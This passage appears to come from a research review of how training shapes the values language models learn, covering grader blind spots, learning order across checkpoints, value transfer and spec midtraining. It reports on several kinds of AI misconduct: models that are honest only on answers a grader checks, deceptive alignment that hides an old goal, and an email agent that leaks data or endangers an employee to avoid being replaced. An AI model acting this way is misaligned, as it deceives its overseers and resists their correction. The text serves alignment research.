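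If only the average matters, as in these formulas, a grader who notices few violations could make up for it with a larger deduction. The economist Gary Becker's model of punishment implies this, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested it by holding the expected fine constant while changing how often audits took place. Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. With each tenfold increase in audit frequency, the trained model won about 4 percentage points more of its comparisons in front of an independent judge. Auditing 2 percent of answers with a heavy fine gave a win rate of 67.2 percent, barely above the 66.6 percent without audits. Rare, heavily weighted examples also made training unstable in An and colleagues' experiments, which may partly explain this result. An experiment that makes violations harder to see and raises the penalty to compensate therefore probably doesn't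 keep the training pressure constant.

The formulas also assume that the model can't predict which answers the grader will check. If it can, a model that is honest on the answers she checks and pleases her on the rest earns more than a consistently honest one whenever $q$ is below 1. The difference is $(1-q)g$ per answer, or 0.8 points in the example.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, imagine an agent that negotiates by email and must keep its messages confidential. One version never discloses anything, and another discloses when doing so would close the deal and nobody would notice. The two behave identically where the grader would notice a disclosure, so training can't favour either. If the grader scores the deal but misses the disclosure, the second version earns more. If nothing is scored, training gives no signal about either version. Baum and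 colleagues conclude that training on rewards can't favour the consistent agent and sometimes selects against it, more strongly when finished tasks are rewarded more.

The argument concerns what the reward favours, and they accept that a network's inductive biases may tilt the result towards one agent or the other. They add that nobody can check this, because that would require observing how the agent behaves when unobserved. This objection is weaker in a laboratory, because a researcher who creates the blind spot herself knows the truth behind every hidden answer and can test the finished model on as many of them as she likes. The objection applies again if the model detects that the conflict test is a test, which is another reason to make test questions look exactly like training questions.

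The matched design could also include rewarded violations, by giving both groups 50 marks that wrongly favour the pleasing answer in addition to the 200 correct marks. In the blind-spot group, all 50 fall on questions without the letter K. A model that is always honest then agrees with 80 percent of the marks, while one that is honest only on questions with the letter K agrees with all of them. In the comparison group, both the correct and the wrong marks fall on random letters, so no rule based on letters can be expected to agree with more than 80 percent. Because both groups get the same number of wrong marks, any difference between them shows whether the network has learned the pattern in the grader's mistakes.

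### Does honesty carry over to claims nobody checks?

The effect of withholding scores depends largely on how the training program handles missing ones. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if she were there.

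Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested three ways of handling unseen rewards with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for overwatering, but it saw these rewards only on steps where it asked for monitoring, and it lost 0.2 points for asking. They trained each version with ten random seeds. When the program counted unseen rewards as zero, the robot asked for monitoring all the time. When the program ignored the unmonitored steps, the robot asked only while watering. When the program trained a reward model on the monitored steps and used its predictions everywhere, the robot soon stopped asking and kept watering the plants properly.

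This matters for language models because training on human feedback usually includes a reward model as well. If raters can't check 80 percent of the answers, the reward model still scores each of them based on what it learned from the rest. The unchecked answers therefore still get feedback, but it is a guess that can be wrong. In other tests, Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that reward models sometimes extended rewards to situations where they didn't apply, and the agents behaved badly as a result. An experiment on observability should therefore record the reward model's scores for the honest and pleasing answers in the hidden pairs.

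The closest evidence on honesty itself comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested models trained only on shopping conversations on three sets of questions about truthfulness, invented facts, flattery and privacy. Models trained with hindsight did better than those trained on immediate ratings, which did worse than the original model. This suggests that honesty learned from shopping conversations, or something related to it, carried over to other subjects. But the models had no reason to think a grader couldn't check their answers to the new questions, so the result shows transfer to new topics more than transfer to cases where a model knows its answers can't be checked.

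Training on checkable tasks can also have the opposite effect, leading a model to make claims it can't support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards for verifiable answers do this, using small models on a synthetic task, programming and school mathematics. It offers a way to predict the effect before training, but the method hasn't been tested on larger models or open-ended questions.

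A researcher could test the carry-over directly by training models on history and medicine questions and giving the grader the answer key only for history. After training, she would use the medical key to measure how honest the models are about medicine. She would compare them with a second group that received the same number of marks, spread over both subjects. She would also have to ask each medical question without the user's opinion, to find out whether a model that gave a false answer can give the true one. No key exists for claims that nobody can check, such as a forecast for the year 2100. For these, she could only ask on behalf of users with different opinions and see whether the forecast changes to suit them.

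## What does the order of learning across checkpoints show?

Testing a finished model can show which value prevails, but not which one the model learned first. To find the order, a researcher saves checkpoints throughout training, runs a conflict test on each one, and records when each value passes a threshold. She has to keep the questions, prompt format and sampling settings the same, because a change in the test could look like a change in the model. She also has to check that early checkpoints can answer the questions. A base model may continue the text instead of answering, so Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" to each question when they tested base models.

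### When learning curves cross

Suppose an assistant is learning honesty and discretion, which here means keeping other people's secrets. The researcher runs one conflict test that sets honesty against pleasing the user and another that sets discretion against pleasing the user. She needs both, because in a single test of honesty against discretion the two shares could never both exceed 50 percent. Here are some invented results:

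| Training steps | Honest answers | Discreet answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 45% | 12% |
| 200 | 62% | 35% |
| 300 | 70% | 65% |
| 400 | 74% | 88% |
| 500 | 77% | 95% |
| 600 | 80% | 97% |

With a threshold of 50 percent, the assistant learns honesty at step 200 and discretion at step 300. With a threshold of 80 percent, the order reverses, and it learns discretion at step 400 and honesty at step 600. If the researcher had saved a checkpoint only every 300 steps, both values would appear to be learned at step 300 under the lower threshold.

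A threshold relative to each value's own peak gives another result. Bhatia and colleagues use a measure called drift time, the share of training steps a model needs to come within the 95 percent confidence interval of a stance's highest or lowest probability. If that interval is five points either way, honesty and discretion both reach the threshold at step 500. If it is ten points, honesty reaches it at step 300 and discretion at step 400. A test with fewer questions has a wider interval, so learning tends to appear earlier even when the model is the same.

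Noise can also make a value seem to pass a threshold too early. On a test of 100 questions, a model that is honest 45 percent of the time has about an 18 percent chance of scoring 50 or more. If it stays at 45 percent for five checkpoints and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint reaches 50 is about 64 percent. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the thresholds before training, requiring two passes in a row, and publishing the full learning curves for every seed.

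### Simple functions before complex ones

The best-known evidence on order comes from image classifiers. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks at each stage of training with a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixel values. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step.) They measured how much of the network's success the linear classifier could account for:

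$$\mu=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L)$$

Here $I(F;Y)$ is the information that the network's answer $F$ gives about the correct answer $Y$, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is the information $F$ still gives about $Y$ once the linear classifier's answer $L$ is known. If the second quantity is zero, the network has learned nothing useful that the linear classifier lacks.

Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's success, until the network was about as accurate as the linear classifier. At the end of this early phase, the linear classifier accounted for 80 percent of the network's success at telling the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from the last five. A control classifier that was equally informative but made its errors at random accounted for only 31 percent, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the match. The comparison slightly favors the linear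 classifier, because several linear classifiers did equally well on this task and the researchers picked the one that best fitted the network.

Nakkiran and colleagues then compared an 18-layer network with smaller networks of two, four and six layers. Early in training, the larger network's success again resembled that of the smaller ones, but the phases were less distinct in the comparisons with the four- and six-layer networks. They say that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the network and its starting weights. Belrose and colleagues extended the idea from functions to statistics of the data in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024).

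An even simpler starting point is to give the same answer whatever the input, which is the "constant solution" in the title of *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024). An early checkpoint that answers "yes" to every question in a conflict test will look honest if "yes" is the honest answer to most of them. The honest answer should therefore be "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half.

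Some theory also supports learning in stages. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proves, for a class of two-layer networks and under technical assumptions, that a network learns the parts of a function one after another. Between parts, training passes near a saddle, a point where the gradient almost vanishes although lower error is still possible. The learning curve stays flat and then changes abruptly. If an AI learned values this way, their order would depend much less on the threshold than it does in the table.

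Nakkiran and colleagues also found that networks retain what the linear classifier gets right, even when training continues until the network fits every example. But a network can still go against the early rule when it conflicts with a later one. The 18-layer network was over 90 percent accurate on a task where no linear classifier does well. Suppose the best linear classifier were right on 70 percent of the pictures. To reach 90 percent, the network would have to disagree with it on at least two thirds of the other 30 percent. In a conflict test made of the pictures the classifier gets wrong, the network would usually go against the rule it learned first.

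### A stronger signal is learned sooner

To show what sets the order, an experiment has to change it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with a model that draws circles to match a given colour and size. They trained it on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which it had never seen. They varied what they call the concept signal, which is how much the picture changes when a concept changes:

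$$\sigma_i=\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $\mathcal G$ is the process that turns the concepts into a picture. The researchers strengthened the signal for colour by increasing the contrast between red and blue, and the signal for size by increasing the difference between large and small. They used 2,048 pictures of each class, so strengthening a concept's signal did not make the concept more frequent. Strengthening the signal resembles amplification in the shortcut studies.

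The model reached 80 percent accuracy on a concept in fewer steps when that concept's signal was stronger. When asked for a small blue circle, it at first tended to produce a small red one if the size signal was stronger than the colour signal, and a large blue one if the colour signal was stronger. The researchers could therefore decide which concept the model got right first by changing the contrast or the sizes.

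Something similar may apply to values. When a user makes a false claim, the honest answer might differ from the pleasing one by a single "not" or by a whole paragraph. A model would probably learn honesty sooner from examples where the whole paragraph differs, even if honesty were equally frequent in both kinds of example.

Park and colleagues also found that a model can have an ability before ordinary prompts reveal it. In one setting, they trained five models that differed only in random seed. Some drew small blue circles on request after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. But when the researchers shifted the models' internal activity in the direction of "blue", or asked for an exaggerated blue, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. In a test with photographs of celebrities, a model still failed to draw women in hats on request after 2 million steps, though changing its internal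 activity could make it do so.

In another version, the researchers removed the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles. The more often they removed it, the longer the model took to learn to draw blue triangles. When they always removed it, the model drew red triangles if asked for blue ones. When they removed it from half the descriptions, three of five models still failed on ordinary requests after 2,000 training steps, although exaggerated requests worked after about 1,000.

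A researcher could run the conflict test on an assistant twice at each checkpoint, once as usual and once with an explicit request for the truth. If the assistant answers honestly on request long before it does so unprompted, it was able to be honest before it tended to be. Only the unprompted answers show a value in the sense used here.

### Easy under one training schedule

The order also depends on the training schedule. Many schedules reduce the step size, which scales each weight update, as training goes on. If the step size falls in a straight line to zero, the first fifth of the steps supplies 36 percent of the total step size and the last fifth only 4 percent. A value that the model starts to learn late may therefore stay weak because the remaining updates are small, not because the value is hard to learn. Plotting the learning curves against the summed step size would show this effect.

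The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. A model trained with Adam learns rare examples faster than one trained with plain gradient descent, so the same data could produce a different order of learning. The order in which the examples are presented can also change it, for instance if all the questions about secrets come in the second half of the training set.

When a model learns a value early, that is therefore evidence that the value was easy for that model to learn under that training schedule. A researcher can strengthen this evidence by shuffling the examples and repeating the training with a constant step size and a second optimiser. To measure how far the value generalises, she also needs a separate learning curve for subjects that are absent from the training data.

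### What later training changes

Developers also set part of the order of learning by choosing what a model learns in supervised fine-tuning and what it learns afterwards. Bhatia and colleagues compared WildChat, a fine-tuning dataset of real chatbot conversations, with Alpaca, a fine-tuning dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3 percent in WildChat took a neutral stance, while 67 percent in Alpaca took a supportive one.

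The models moved towards the stance that was more common in their training data. The small Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat. The same base model became only 1 point more neutral but 15 points more supportive after training on Alpaca. This fits the idea that models learn frequent values, but the datasets also differ in style and source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

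The next stage was preference optimisation, with three algorithms. PPO trains a separate reward model and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. DPO makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting model. SimPO doesn't compare the language model with the starting model, and it changes the language model only slightly once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

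Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that standard preference data change little holds better for some topics than others. Training on the UltraFeedback dataset raised the probability of a supportive stance on abortion by 5 to 11 points, depending on the algorithm. On climate change, the increase was 1 point with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO. The largest of these increases exceeds the 15-point rise in support on immigration after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

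The researchers' synthetic preference data paired a supportive answer with an opposing one for each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, support on immigration rose by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, and didn't change with PPO. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model toward opposition, but opposition didn't become its main stance.

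PPO changed the values more when its penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. An early value may therefore survive PPO because the developer set a strong penalty, so experiments on persistence should report the penalty's strength and test several strengths.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Google DeepMind's own models. The company's interpretability team applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning data to a model that had only been pretrained. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together seemed to account for most safety-relevant properties, while later stages such as reinforcement learning did not. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

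Neither study reversed the order of the training stages, so their results don't show whether supervised fine-tuning matters most because it comes first or because of how it works.

### Twelve coloured shapes

Brown and Young reversed the order of the training stages in their maze experiment. They tested agents after training rather than at every checkpoint, so their study is about the order of teaching, not the order in which an agent learns within one stage.

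Each training maze was an eight-by-eight grid containing a goal object. There were 12 possible goals, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. For a second analysis, they added agents trained with a distractor, an object that earns no reward, which brought the total to 298.

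In the test mazes, each agent had to choose between two objects. Adding a new colour and two new shapes made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent met every pair 100 times. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Under this formula, an agent that chooses A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time must choose A over C 88 percent of the time. Despite this constraint, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs. That figure covers the larger group of agents and excludes pairs where an agent chose the two options at rates less than 10 percentage points apart. It shows that each agent's choices were consistent, but since the scores come from the agent's own choices, it doesn't show that anyone could predict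 those choices from the agent's training.

The agents generally preferred shape to colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Values from the first stage persisted. After training on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage. To check that agents didn't just like blue in general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place. Agents valued the feature much more if it had been part of their first goal.

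Agents learned less about a new feature when the new goal also had a feature they already pursued. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This resembles gradient starvation, because an agent that already heads for red objects makes few errors that could teach it about crosses. The learning curves fit this explanation, since some agents' reward did not drop when the goal changed to one with a feature they already pursued.

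Reversing the stages changed the outcome when the two goals shared a feature. Agents often valued the cross much less if it came in the second stage. When the goals shared no features, the order had no strong effect.

The 96 two-stage agents are not fully independent, because they are copies of 12 first-stage agents, each trained with a single seed. A peculiarity of one first-stage run would carry over to eight two-stage agents. Repeating the first stage with new seeds would be the most useful addition.

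### Predicting values from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history, with a method they call latent policy gradients. They replace the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, $w$, and simulate how training would change them. An object's value is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's features. The saliency matrix $S$ determines how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The higher an object's value, the more likely the simulated agent is to choose it over the other object or over reaching neither.

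In the simulation, training on a goal changes the numbers in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach it. A setting called $\tau$ stops this process when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If there is no distractor and the stage runs to completion, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi_g$$

where $\phi_g$ lists the goal's features and $v_g$ is its value before the stage. The fraction contains the amount of value still missing, and the rest of the formula divides that amount among the goal's features.

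Suppose training stops at a value of 2, all features are equally salient and don't affect each other, and they all start at 0. The simulation then gives these feature values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. Red and cross split the missing 1 point equally, so the cross ends at 0.5 instead of 1, while the diamond keeps its value. This simulated agent would choose a black diamond over a black cross, even though it trained on a cross last. A blue diamond and a red cross share no features, so all four features end at 1 in either order.

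Real features differ in salience. In the version fitted to all the agents, training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the new value to the cross, while training on a red diamond gives slightly more to red than to the diamond. This matches the preferences described above, but the researchers fitted the matrix to those same agents, so the match isn't independent evidence.

The better test is on agents that were not used for fitting. The loss in this table measures how far the predicted choices are from the real ones, and lower is better.

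| Prediction method | Loss on held-out agents | Loss on two-stage agents, after fitting only single-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Knowing the first stage clearly helps, but knowing the order of the stages adds little on held-out agents. One likely reason is that 48 of the 96 two-stage histories without distractors have two goals that share no feature, and order matters little in those histories. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

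The formula also suggests why early values persist. A stage without distractors changes only the values of its own goal's features and of features that resemble them. A maze with only a red cross gives no evidence that pursuing a blue diamond would be a mistake, so the diamond's value doesn't fall. Including a distractor adds a term to the equations that lowers the value of the distractor's features. A stricter test of persistence would therefore place blue diamonds in the second-stage mazes, where the agent would lose points by taking a detour to reach one.

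Language models may behave similarly, since standard preference datasets rarely contradict the values from supervised fine-tuning, and those values often survive.

### Would an old goal survive as a hidden motive?

An early goal might also survive because the new goal is a means to it. In *Sticky goals* (2022), Hubinger proposed testing whether gradient descent replaces an existing goal or keeps it and puts it to a new use. He wanted to understand deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different goal behaves well in training so that training won't change that goal.

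In his example, an agent first learns to build houses out of diamonds in one area of the game Minecraft. The researcher then locks it out of that area and rewards it only for collecting diamonds, alternating this training with unrewarded periods when the agent can do as it likes. If it goes back to building diamond houses in those periods, it may have been collecting diamonds in order to build houses. If it only collects diamonds, the new goal has probably replaced the old one.

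Hubinger also suggested a version for language models. A researcher trains a model to imitate users of the forum 4chan, and then to write comments that a second program can't tell apart from those on Reddit's politics forum. She then looks for situations in which the model goes back to writing like a 4chan user but the original pretrained model would not. He thought that simply training the model on the Reddit comments wouldn't work, because "a 4chan user posting on Reddit" would no longer be a plausible description of what it had learned.

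One commenter offered to bet ten to one against the old goal surviving in the Minecraft version, predicting that the agent would not build houses more than 90 percent of the time. Another expected it to fail because the agent wouldn't be good at reasoning about means and ends. A third asked for evidence that the training method can carry anything over, such as a skill. Without that evidence, an agent that builds no houses might show only that nothing survives the second stage. Hubinger made a similar point.

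Brown and Young's agents show that preferences can carry over between stages, but they can't settle the bet, because reaching a red cross is never a step towards reaching a blue diamond. In the keys-and-chests maze built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse needs a key to open a chest, so this maze would allow a cheaper version of the test. A researcher could train agents to open chests, then reward them only for collecting keys in mazes without chests. At every checkpoint of the second stage, she would put copies of the agents in mazes with chests, without rewarding or training them there, and count the chests they open. A control group trained only on keys would show how often agents open chests by accident.

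## How do realistic values generalise in language models?

Most of the experiments described so far set an intended value against one rival and varied the training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* instead kept the amount of training the same and varied the value. Liu and colleagues took values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, trained a separate copy of a language model on each one, and measured how the copy's other values changed.

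### One value per model

The researchers began with 211 behaviours that another team had extracted from the constitution. They kept a behaviour only if it was a single clear trait, a grader could recognise it in one reply, and a model could plausibly write a reply showing the opposite. After removing near-duplicates and a few unsuitable items, they had 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, keeping quiet about personal political opinions and leaving out padding. Requiring opposite replies tends to exclude the most serious values, because models usually refuse to write the bad answers needed for contrast, for example on biological weapons.

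The researchers trained models on individual values in two ways. For preference training with DPO, another language model judged which answer in each of 334,610 pairs from public datasets better followed each value. The researchers then assigned 4,000 pairs to each of 49 values. The public data contained too few pairs for the other 17, so the values' natural frequencies are far from equal. For supervised fine-tuning, a language model wrote 5,000 demonstrations of each of the 66 values, under instructions to put that value above everything else. The researchers used four base models (Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion) and produced 460 fine-tuned models in all.

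The conflict test has 11,188 scenarios, each of which sets two of the 66 values against each other. In one, someone standing in the garden wants a clear yes or no on whether to prune the roses today. The assistant can give the confident answer the user wants or admit that it depends on local conditions. A language model scored how far each reply followed each of the two values. Let $a$ be a model's average score for value $v_2$ before training and $a'$ its score after training on value $v_1$. The transfer from $v_1$ to $v_2$ is

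$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for candour, and training on tact raises this to 0.8. This closes half of the original 0.4 gap to a perfect score, so the transfer is 0.5. If training on tact instead lowers candour to 0.3, the model loses half of its original score, so the transfer is −0.5.

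Training on a value raised that value by an average of 0.26 to 0.42 on this scale, depending on the model and method. It also changed other values. In the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, the trained value rose by an average of 0.33, while the others moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half as much. The largest fall was 0.79.

Every value had the same amount of data, so differences between the values' scores might show an effect of simplicity. Liu and colleagues show the scores for individual values only as heatmaps, and they don't name the values that moved most easily or spread furthest. They instead analyse whether anyone could have predicted the pattern.

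### Predicting which values move together

The researchers compared several ways of measuring how similar two values are before training. One used only descriptions, turning the sentence that defines each value into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Another used persona vectors. The model writes replies that support a value and replies that oppose it, and the persona vector is the average difference in its internal activations between the two sets. Two values count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

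Transfer between values had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the similarity of their persona vectors, but only 0.05 with the similarity of their descriptions. If human guesses resemble the description measure, a designer who guesses from the wording which values will support each other would do little better than chance. Persona vector similarity still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. No similarity measure of this kind could have scored above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer needn't be.

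An earlier and smaller pilot, described in *may research note*, found a similar result. It used nine prohibitions, such as a ban on white lies, and one main model. Persona vectors correlated with transfer at about 0.32, while the results of training a different model on the same prohibitions correlated with it at about 0.63. When the researchers repeated the training with different random splits of the data, the results correlated at about 0.8, so part of any measured pattern of transfer is noise.

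Similarity also matters when a model learns several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, with 2,000 pairs per value. They then gave the model a conversation containing a reply that violated one of the values, presented as the model's own, and had the user ask for more. Models returned to their values more often when the values in their set had more similar persona vectors ($\rho = 0.43$). Similarity of descriptions again made no clear difference.

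### What equal data leaves uncontrolled

Each value had four thousand pairs, but the values may not have been equally frequent in training, because one pair can teach several values. The researchers assigned each pair to at most one value, yet a pair in which frank criticism beats empty praise can teach honest feedback, resisting social pressure and telling uncomfortable truths. Some of the transfer between related values may therefore be direct training on both.

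The values also started from different levels, so equal data didn't give them equal gradient signals, and they differ in how much text separates the good answer from the bad one. The design doesn't vary observability, since every pair comes with a mark.

Each value had only one dataset per training method, so a peculiarity of the dataset can look like a property of the value. Some results suggest that this matters. The transfer patterns of different base models correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when the models shared a training method and therefore the same data. The correlations between DPO and supervised fine-tuning were only 0.58 to 0.69, even within one base model. The two methods differ in both algorithm and data, so either could explain the lower correlations. Training on a second, independently written dataset for each value would help separate the effects of algorithm and data.

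The same Qwen model also labelled the preference pairs, wrote the demonstrations, generated the scenarios and scored the replies. If it misinterprets a value, the same error will affect both the training data and the test scores, and the results will look cleaner than they are.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the content of the data more tightly in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained models on three negative beliefs about the self (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. These beliefs aren't values in the sense used here, but they raise the same question of how far training generalises. Every training set contained the same everyday situations and questions, such as reacting to a late bus, and only the replies differed.

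The test was a questionnaire with 96 situations, in which the model chose among six replies, one for each belief. In ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, training on immediate reactions also affected answers to other kinds of question, such as how the model would cope or explain an event. The model chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, from a baseline of about 17 percent. Training on neutral replies to the same situations didn't have this effect. A general shift towards gloom or cheer explained only part of the rise, since the trained belief made up 46 to 52 percent of the choices with the same tone, compared with 33 percent for an even split. Models trained to seem unlovable were an exception, and moved more towards "worthless".

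In another test, Wu, Li and colleagues kept the sentences the same and changed their presentation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model shifted by 22 points when the sentences were its own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Changing the format can therefore halve the effect of the same sentences, so researchers who compare values have to match the format as well as the number of examples.

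### Deep values and surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models pick up a value or a surface feature when the two always occur together, using the same design as the coloured-shapes experiment described earlier. The models learned in context, from examples in the prompt, and their weights did not change, so the results show what finished models infer about a user, not what values they acquire in training.

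The prompt shows 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user has made between AI products. In one set, the user always prefers a legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and always works the same way. Either avoiding harm or adapting to the user could explain every choice. The test question swaps the pairing, so one tool avoids harm but always works the same way, while the other corrects past errors and adapts to its user. The model has to predict which tool the user would choose.

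The researchers took 11 deep values from moral philosophy and psychology, including justice, fidelity and tradition. Crowdworkers helped select 20 pairs of surface preferences that people consider shallow and neutral, such as formal or informal address. Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the models followed the deep value 30 percent of the time, below the 50 percent that random answers would give.

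| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to reason first | Told to follow the deep value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

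The number of examples made almost no difference, with rates of 31, 30 and 30 percent. Like the sums given to Gopher, none of the added examples distinguishes between the two candidates. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

A low rate of predicting the deep value isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone choosing software may care more about whether it adapts. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the deep value isn't always reasonable. But the rate stayed at about 33 percent even when the prompt told the models to go by the deep value, which made the task clear. The models could match the values accurately when the researchers named them in the options, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the examples. People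 identified the matching option 91 percent of the time, but they had been told the user's value, so that figure isn't a human score on the same task.

Models followed some deep values much more often than others. They followed tradition 51 percent of the time and universalism 42 percent, while fidelity and self-improvement came last. The researchers asked the models to rate each value and found that the models were more likely to pick up values they rated as distinctive and less likely to pick up those they rated as popular. This is only a correlation across 11 values, but it suggests that a value can be familiar to a model and still be hard to recognise in a list of choices.

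### Documents that tip the balance

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study done at Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a way for developers to settle what ambiguous examples mean before the model sees them. After pre-training, they trained the model on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a text that describes how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned it on sample conversations.

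In the simplest experiment, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model were first trained on documents about different specs. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the copy with the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy with the pro-American spec endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The result held on average over four seeds.

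The fine-tuning data were identical, so neither their frequency nor their wording can explain the difference. Each model's documents must have made one reading of the data easier to learn. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that simplicity depends on what a model has already learned. But the documents also mentioned the favoured value many times, so its frequency across the whole of training changed too. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

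The researchers then tried a more serious case. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Here are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
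|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Models that read the documents also needed fewer sample conversations to reach similar performance. When those conversations had no written-out reasoning, one model needed about 40 times fewer and the other about 60 times fewer. More pre-training had a similar effect in the RoBERTa experiments. On Qwen3-32B, though, fine-tuning alone caught up when it used many conversations that included reasoning. The scaling results come from one seed. The spec also dealt directly with the motives the test was designed to provoke, so the transfer was from talking about self-preservation to acting on it, rather than from one value to another.

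Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added reasons for them, and the third instead added detailed sub-rules, matching the second in length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but reasons did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this fell from 20 percent to 12 percent with sub-rules and to 2 percent with reasons. The shortest spec worked least well, which suggests that a shorter value is not always easier to apply.

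### How few examples undo it

Anthropic was testing its own method, so an outside test is useful. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers outside the large developers. They invented a world in which the model assigns ships to trade routes and can either choose the most profitable ship or follow a charter with seven rules. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents that favoured either profit or the charter. After general instruction training, the model was given 8,192 sample decisions.

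| Motive in the documents | Choices that follow it when all samples fit both motives | The same when 2% of samples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

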